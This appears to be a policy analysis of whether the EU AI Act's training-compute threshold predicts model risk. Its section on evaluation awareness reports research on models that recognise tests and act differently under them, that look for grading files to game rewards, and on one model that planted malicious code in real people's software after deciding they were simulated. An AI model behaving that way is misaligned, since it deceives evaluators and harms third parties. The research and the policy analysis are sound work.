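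On a few tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* describes tasks that contain an easier distractor task, and others with examples that are correct but misleading. Larger models apparently did worse on these because they were better at picking up the wrong pattern. Some of the trends later reversed at still larger scale, so a regulator who knew only a model's training compute could not tell whether performance on such a task was still falling with scale or had started to improve.

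### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Providers must evaluate models above the threshold, but an evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way afterwards. That is less safe to assume if the model can recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a study in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developer intends).

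Results could be badly distorted if a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real situations but never in those it treats as tests. If it treats 960 of 1,000 trials as tests, only the other 40 show its normal behaviour, and evaluators can expect to see two violations. They would estimate a rate of 0.2 percent, 25 times too low.

This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may conclude that it is not, or may behave no differently. If it considered this just as often in real use, the tests would still be representative. The 96 percent figure is therefore a reason to doubt good test results, but it does not show that they were wrong.

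Evidence on how behaviour changes is recent and contradictory. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts a model to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference with the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The experiment covers a single environment and took only a few days, and peralice calls it tentative.

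In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations with real users. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses wrongly what the evaluators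 want can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

A model that falsely believes it is in a simulation can cause serious consequences. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thinks nothing is real.

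Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction to their results, because they don't know the direction of the error. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in these tests, but Anthropic and UK AISI, the two organisations closest to the July incident, disagree on whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test.

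*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. As cheema points out, the report contains almost nothing about whether the choices became better or worse.

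Test awareness has some connection with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It used simple classifiers, called probes, trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a test or ordinary use. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law. The power law cannot hold indefinitely, because the measure of the probes' success has a maximum. A successful probe shows only that the model represents the difference internally, and the model may not use that information.

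Large scale is not necessary either. The probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters. At the best layer, they ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Post-training probably matters at least as much as scale. Hobbhahn put the rate of test awareness at 1 to 2 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Some of these models searched for the file containing the grading program and reasoned about what the grader would reward, a plausible effect of rewarding high scores. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models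 went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Larger training runs alone can't easily explain such a rapid change.

Developers are trying to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which the new model continues anonymised conversations with an earlier model. To check whether public conversations would also work, OpenAI had five of its models write new final answers to about 100,000 of them, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misconduct with estimates from real use. The approach should work best where people use the new model much as they used the old one, and is less suited to abilities the old model lacked, since nobody had reason to ask for them.

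Test awareness also gives regulators a reason to keep measuring training compute, because a model cannot change that figure by recognising a test. But the figure only determines which models need an evaluation, and the result of the evaluation still depends on how the model behaves during the test.

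## Whether more compute means more danger to users and the public

The German rationale is about danger to a model's users, whereas the AI Act's systemic risk mainly concerns the public, the market and society as a whole. In the cases legislators fear most, the user is the source of the danger. If someone breaks into a hospital's network with a model's help, the model did what the user wanted, and the break-in harms patients who may never have used a model themselves.

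Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish individual risk, which affects a limited number of people, from systemic risk, which is collective or structural. Their criteria for systemic risk are how large the harm could be, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether it could cascade through connected systems. If a chatbot invents a dosage and poisons one patient, the harm is serious but meets none of these criteria.

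The difference affects which risks providers above the threshold have to examine. Most of them can follow the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that the European Commission accepts as a way to comply. Its signatories must all assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Hacker and colleagues point out, the list leaves out discrimination and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Providers might still identify these through the Code's general procedure for identifying risks, but that is uncertain. An unforeseen false answer is the most obvious danger to a user, so the duties that follow from the threshold mostly address risks other than the one the German rationale describes.

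### How capability can lead to harm

The most obvious danger from a more capable model is misuse. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, and a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help terrorists find toxins. A more capable model helps attackers more, but it also helps defenders. Heim and Koessler therefore include the balance between offence and defence among the factors that determine how much risk a capability creates.

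A model can also malfunction. A more capable model may fail less often but do more damage each time, because people rely on it for more serious work. Heim and Koessler conceded in 2024 that nobody could say which effect is larger, because the data do not exist. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the German rationale, which depends on malfunction more than on any other route to harm.

Third, a model may pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in other people's software during a test in July 2026, it was dangerous because it was able to hack. A weak model that tried the same thing would have achieved little. A regulator can therefore learn something from training compute about how much damage such a model could do, but much less about whether it will try to do any.

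Reach multiplies the other three, because a better model attracts more users, so any flaw in it affects more people. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, a submission to the German parliament's digital committee, Muller (2023) warned that widely used models can become single points of failure, spreading errors and biases into the many products built on them. Reach also connects the danger to users with the risk to the public, since bad medical advice from a chatbot becomes a public health problem when ten million people receive it.

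Training compute is a poor guide to how many people use a model, however. A small model costs less to run than a large one and can end up in more products. The Act partly allows for this, since recital 111 also lets a model qualify as posing systemic risk if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. A report for the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, looks at risks such as bias that become relevant once many people use a model, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier.

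### What a compute total leaves out

The simplest way to combine the two parts of risk, the probability of harm and its severity, is to multiply them:

risk = probability × severity

For misuse, the probability depends on how many people try to do harm, how many of them get the model to help, and how many then succeed. Two invented models show how these factors interact:

| | Larger model, guarded | Smaller model, unguarded |
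|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who get the model's help | 1% | 100% |
| Share of those who succeed | 20% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 2 | 50 |

The larger model makes an attacker four times as likely to succeed, but its safeguards block 99 of every 100 attackers. Training compute mainly affects the success rate. It does not directly affect how many people want to cause harm, or whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or lets anyone download it. The calculation also includes attackers who would have succeeded without any model, and a regulator would want to subtract them.

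A July 2026 test shows why safeguards and capability need separate measurements. UK AISI and the American government's centre for AI standards, CAISI (2026), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights (its trained parameters) were about to become public. They had it try to take over a simulated company network, an attack that requires 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, and the public versions keep them on. The test therefore shows that K3 was less capable at hacking, but not which model was the greater danger to the public.

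*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, what they can do, and how well society has prepared. Compute is an even less direct proxy. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

The correlation weakens with each link in such a chain. Suppose all three links were linear, each with a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and each quantity were related to the others only through its neighbours. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real correlations, least of all the one between capability and risk.

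Other industries set limits on risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Such limits can be compared directly with the harm they are meant to prevent, unlike a limit of 10^25 operations on training compute. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of the risk from AI still too unreliable to replace compute limits.

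Safety might also improve with scale, which would weaken the link between compute and danger. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and training compute. Many of the safety scores rose with both, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores for social bias were only weakly correlated with capability. On WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. The models in the study are now old, but the mixed results are a good reason not to treat safety as a single quantity that rises or falls with compute.

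### Political persuasion

Persuasion is one of the few potentially harmful abilities for which researchers have measured the effect of scale in experiments with real people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and showed them to 25,982 people. The returns to size diminished sharply, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic.

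A single message is a weak test of a chatbot's persuasiveness because a chatbot can also answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

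Training with ten times the compute made a model 1.59 points more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, the gain was 0.32 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

Post-training made a larger difference. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.76. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.50 points, and the researchers assumed that both versions had the same pre-training compute. At 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute for the same gain. The March 2025 version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

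The researchers then tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. Its training took 7.5 × 10^23 operations, about a thirteenth of the European threshold. At each turn, the model produced at least twelve possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o, which was trained with an estimated fifty times as much compute.

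The second model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on more than 56,000 conversations, so that result depended on a large model contributing to every reply. But the training compute of Llama 3.1 8B doesn't include that contribution, so a regulator who looked only at that total would miss it.

Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised persuasion by 2.29 points compared with simply asking them to be as persuasive as possible, a larger gain than from a tenfold increase in compute. Persuasion is not harmful in itself, but the instructions and post-training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and over a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later. More compute somewhat increases the potential for harm from persuasion, but fine-tuning and instructions can increase it more.

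### Hacking skill and training data

Moonshot's next model allows a rare comparison of how training data contribute to a dangerous skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in October 2026, and the Kimi launch post describes it as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training compute. During this work, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning.

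Moonshot took this material out before the release and kept the general programming tasks, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model had three attempts to write an attack that would let it run any code it liked. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

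| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model kept most of its new skill. Its score had risen by 57.2 points from K3, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5 points, or about a sixth of that gain.

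This supports the legislators' premise better than the persuasion study does. The model became much better at hacking while its developer was training it for hundreds of other kinds of work, and filtering the data undid only a small part of the gain. If dangerous skills grow out of general ability like this, a measure of general ability will reflect some of the danger. The support for compute in particular is weaker, because Moonshot changed its methods and data along with the amount of compute, so the rise from 33.3 percent can't be credited to compute alone.

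The score is also weak evidence of how much danger the release added. Constantin reports that an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, solved 85.7 percent of the tasks by Moonshot's count, so attackers could already use a slightly better tool. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a determined user could try to train the missing material back in.

### Harm from models far below the threshold

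Some of the clearest harm to individuals comes from models that took very little compute to train. "Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The 2026 reform of the AI Act added a ban on these apps, which has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for providers that break the rules on general-purpose models.

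Operators of these apps rarely disclose which model they use, but many are thought to rely on open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The model card for an early version of Stable Diffusion gives a training time of 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, whose peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second. At 30 percent utilisation, the hardware formula gives:

150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10^22

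That is a two-hundredth of the European threshold. Even at full utilisation, the total would be about a sixtieth of it. The harm also began years before anyone trained a model with 10^25 operations, the level at which the threshold is set. DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them look naked, appeared in 2019.

Text models have caused concern at an even smaller scale. Muller told the Bundestag committee about a Belgian man who killed himself after a long exchange with a chatbot, which his widow blamed for his death. Press reports at the time said the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens, so by the 6PD rule its training took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/700 of the threshold.

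Cases like these show that a model below the threshold can harm its users or the people in their photographs. They don't prove that compute and harm are unrelated, because small models far outnumber large ones and would feature in many incidents even if each were less dangerous. A fair comparison would need the number of injuries per million uses for models of different sizes, and no such figures exist.

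### The case for a threshold aimed at rare, large harms

Defenders of the threshold reply that it is meant to find models that might cause harm on the scale of a whole society, not to catch a nudification app. Heim and Koessler argue that most rules on AI should not depend on compute. Bias in hiring or education comes largely from how someone applies a model, so the Act deals with it through its rules on prohibited practices and high-risk systems. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with a general-purpose model of any size, so the duties that apply to all providers should address them. Liability and criminal law also apply regardless of compute.

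The nudification ban fits this reply because it applies to systems of any size. It also shows that the reply depends on lawmakers writing the other rules in time and authorities enforcing them. The ban came seven years after DeepNude. Providers now need adequate technical safeguards before they bring a system to market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

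Hacker and colleagues raise a different objection, that small models can also harm society as a whole. They mention disinformation written with long-established language models, and image-recognition models that discriminated on a large scale. If thousands of employers screened applicants with products built on the same small model, a single bias could shut a whole group out of work. The high-risk rules would bind the companies that sell the screening products, but the developer of the underlying model would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designated the model.

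Even if the defenders are right that other parts of the law protect users, their reply doesn't support the German rationale, because danger to users then cannot be the main reason for the threshold. The better reason is the risk of major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety, as listed in the European Commission's *Recital 110*.

Harms of that kind can be severe enough to matter even when they are very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack that costs €100 billion is an expected loss of €100 million a year. That justifies some expensive testing, even though the attack will probably never happen.

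Such a probability is hard to estimate from experience. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If 50 models were each used for two years without a catastrophe, the record would cover 100 model-years, and the annual risk per model could still be as high as 3 percent. Regulators would need 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the risk was below the British nuclear limit of one in 10,000. For the same reason, if no model above or below the threshold of 10^25 operations had caused a catastrophe, regulators could not tell from that record whether models above it carry more of this risk than models below it.

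## Where compute and capability come apart

Because there is no usable accident record, the case for the threshold depends on how well compute indicates capability. The best-known argument that compute is a poor indicator is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

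Hooker accepts that scale makes some risks worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorise more of the rare passages in their training data, which can leak private information. But these effects already appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

Much of the evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.6 percent to 77.2 percent within two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B.

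These comparisons count parameters, which are not the same as compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the 6PD rule training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as for Llama 3 8B. That comparison supports Hooker. BLOOM's developers trained it on only 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations. An 8-billion-parameter model passes that total after about 8 trillion tokens, so a small model that beats BLOOM may have used more compute.

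### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute. They remove duplicates and junk from the training data, change the model's architecture and improve the program that adjusts the parameters. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023, when the negotiators agreed on the threshold, would take 10^25/3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years later.

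The real rate is uncertain. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates of a two- to sixfold fall per year. Patel and Han (2026) measured it more recently in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a representative public text dataset. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They couldn't compare losses, because a model's loss on a given text depends partly on how closely its training data resemble that text.

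Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44, or about 1.9 per year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2-fold (low estimate) | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold (assumed above) | 3.7 × 10^23 |
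| 6-fold (high estimate) | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The rate of 1.9 is probably too low for the largest training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small runs and more as training compute grows. Patel and Han's runs used a million times less compute than 10^25 FLOP, and they relied only on public methods and data. On the other hand, progress on easy benchmarks doesn't show that the compute needed for hard abilities falls at the same pace. Even at a factor of 1.9 per year, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over three and a half years.

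Whether the threshold wrongly excludes models trained with less compute depends on what "high-impact capabilities" means. Under the static reading that Hacker and Holweg prefer, the standard stays near the level of 2024, so the threshold misses a growing number of models that reach this level with less compute. Under the dynamic reading, a 2026 model that only equals the best of 2023 no longer belongs in the class, so the threshold correctly excludes it.

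### OpenAI's pretraining record

Leading companies rarely publish how fast their pretraining improves, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

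GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). This means that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 48 percent for the unreleased model.

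Most of this progress is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The chart shows dates, not training operations, so it doesn't show whether the link between compute and capability has changed. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. If OpenAI used far more compute, the faster fall is roughly what one would expect if compute is a good proxy. If it learned to get a lower loss from the same compute, the figure of 10^25 is going out of date faster than before.

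A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks both happened at once. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research along with computing capacity it had not been able to use. The line would then be steep because the company was catching up, and the pace might not last. The measurement is also in doubt, because OpenAI concedes that the test set is small and because it changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which can shift the loss per token even if the predictions are equally good.

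Recent evidence complicates the argument from compute to loss and from loss to capability. For years, capability rose while loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages. In 2026 the loss dropped steeply, but two capability indexes continued on their existing trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

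### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can usually check, such as mathematics problems or code. Training then makes the token sequences that led to success more probable. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of this training, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

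DeepSeek's work on its R1 models, published in January 2025, isolates the effect better. The company produced R1-Zero by training the base model of DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning alone. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek later reported that this training used 512 chips for about 198 hours. That is roughly 100,000 chip-hours, or about 4 percent of the 2.7 million used to pretrain V3.

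The AI Act counts the operations in this extra training, but they barely change the total. V3's training compute was a third of the threshold, and R1's was still far below it. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same problems, while OpenAI's o1, one of the most advanced models of the time, scored 79.2 percent. R1 is the clearest known case of a model that the threshold missed, at least in mathematics, and it counts as a miss under both the static and dynamic readings.

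Reinforcement learning does not improve every ability equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress from around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, along with more inference compute and written-out reasoning. Because these changes came within the same few months, nobody can say how much each contributed. One of four metrics, based on the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on.

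The timing also differed between companies. In a continuing thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One explanation is that each company's progress sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data are sparse, but a regulator who watched only training compute would have had little chance of predicting either date.

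This gap could narrow. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. At that scale, reinforcement learning noticeably raises the total compute counted under the law.

### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and a smaller "student" model trains on them. The student learns from worked examples of good solutions, so it doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

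DeepSeek distilled R1 into several small open models using about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. One of these models, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5 percent of the AIME problems. GPT-4o, whose estimated training compute is well above the European threshold, solved 9.3 percent in the same comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model was built on an Alibaba mathematics model trained on about 19 trillion tokens in all, which works out to less than 10^24 operations. The distillation added only about a thousandth to that, even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them three times.

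The student was not better than GPT-4o in general. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 49.1 percent and GPT-4o scored 49.9 percent. Distillation passed on a way of working through problems much more readily than broad knowledge, and the student's training in mathematics no doubt helped on AIME.

DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME. A model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6 percent. Because the teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's compute total, that total tends to understate what the student can do. In this case, adding R1's compute would not have put the student over the threshold, because R1 was below it too.

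### Inference compute

A trained model can often do better if it uses more computation to answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish between having the model write a longer chain of reasoning and having it make many separate attempts, from which the operator picks an answer. R1-Zero averaged 71.0 percent on AIME with a single attempt per problem. When DeepSeek let the same trained model answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7 percent.

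Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. If a model succeeds with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring when an attacker can test code against a copy of the target and see at once whether it works. Real attempts are not fully independent, though, and a model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail all 64 times.

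Answering one question takes very little compute compared with training. At two operations per active parameter per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens from R1-Zero takes 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^4, or about 7.4 × 10^14 operations. Sixty-four such answers take one seventy-millionth of the compute used to train V3. The European threshold doesn't count inference compute, although the total across all users is large. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say that inference often uses substantially more compute than training for the leading models.

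Hooker mentions other ways to improve a model while it is in use. A model connected to a search tool can look up recent information, which matters for risks that depend on current knowledge, such as cyberattacks. A longer context window lets it read whole books before answering. Developers also combine several models and tools in one product, so a dangerous ability may come from the combination, even though the compute threshold applies to each model separately.

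*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, though thresholds remain useful for a first screening. That is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but extra inference compute works better on a better model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that earlier language models gained little from it because their individual attempts were too weak. They add that accuracy typically rises only with the logarithm of the compute used, so each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. A weak model can partly catch up with a strong one by using a lot of inference compute, but the strong model's owner can use the same amount.

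### Specialised models

According to Hooker, notable biology models use far fewer operations than the largest language models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, for example, used six times as many operations as the American threshold for biological data, which is 10^23, but only 6 percent of the European threshold.

In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used versions of the Evo genome models with 7 billion parameters to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. By the 6PD rule, even the newer of these models took only about 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the European threshold. The viruses cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But a biosecurity official would want to know that a model can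 design working viral genomes, which general chatbots trained with a hundred times the compute were not built to do.

A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily help. Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, and a model that reads and writes only DNA probably isn't one, however much compute its developer uses. The American order did have a separate limit for biology, but Hooker found that xTrimoPGLM and similar models were above or near that limit and did not seem to pose a decidedly different risk from their predecessors.

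### Ordinary models above the threshold

In 2024, Hooker complained that the thresholds applied to almost none of the models in use. The European threshold of 10^25 operations now has the opposite problem of covering too many models, because training runs of that size are getting cheaper. GovAI's forecast uses an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same number of chips would finish a training run of that size in less than a quarter of the time after three years.

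Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold per year, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. In 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra used five times the threshold. If compute continued to grow at that rate after Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use roughly 350 to 500 times the threshold.

GovAI's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations of training compute by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, with each year adding more than the year before. Its median forecast for models above 10^26 operations is 81. GovAI projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models as developers had done between 2017 and 2023. Both figures are worldwide, and not all of these models will fall under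 European law.

In the same forecast, a steady 14 to 16 models per year would come within a factor of ten of the compute used in the largest run to date. That is about 55 models between April 2025 and the end of 2028, out of some 135 that would newly cross 10^25. These figures are medians and don't add up exactly, but more than half of the new models above the threshold would have used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run when they came out.

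Companies object to this bluntness. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that models above a threshold may pose no greater risk than models below it, and that scrutinising them could draw safety staff away from work on present harms. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. Hooker adds an example of extra compute used for a harmless purpose. A model trained on many languages has to divide its capacity among them, so it needs more compute to perform as well in each as a model trained on that language alone. Adding Yoruba and Thai could therefore push a model over the threshold without making it any better at chemistry.

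Whether the law catches too many models again depends on how one reads "most advanced". Under the dynamic reading it does, because most of the newly covered models don't belong in the class. Under the static reading they do belong, because newer models generally get more out of the same compute, but the threshold then misses efficient models that belong too. Missing those models is defensible only under the dynamic reading, so no fixed threshold can be right under both.

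### The largest training runs

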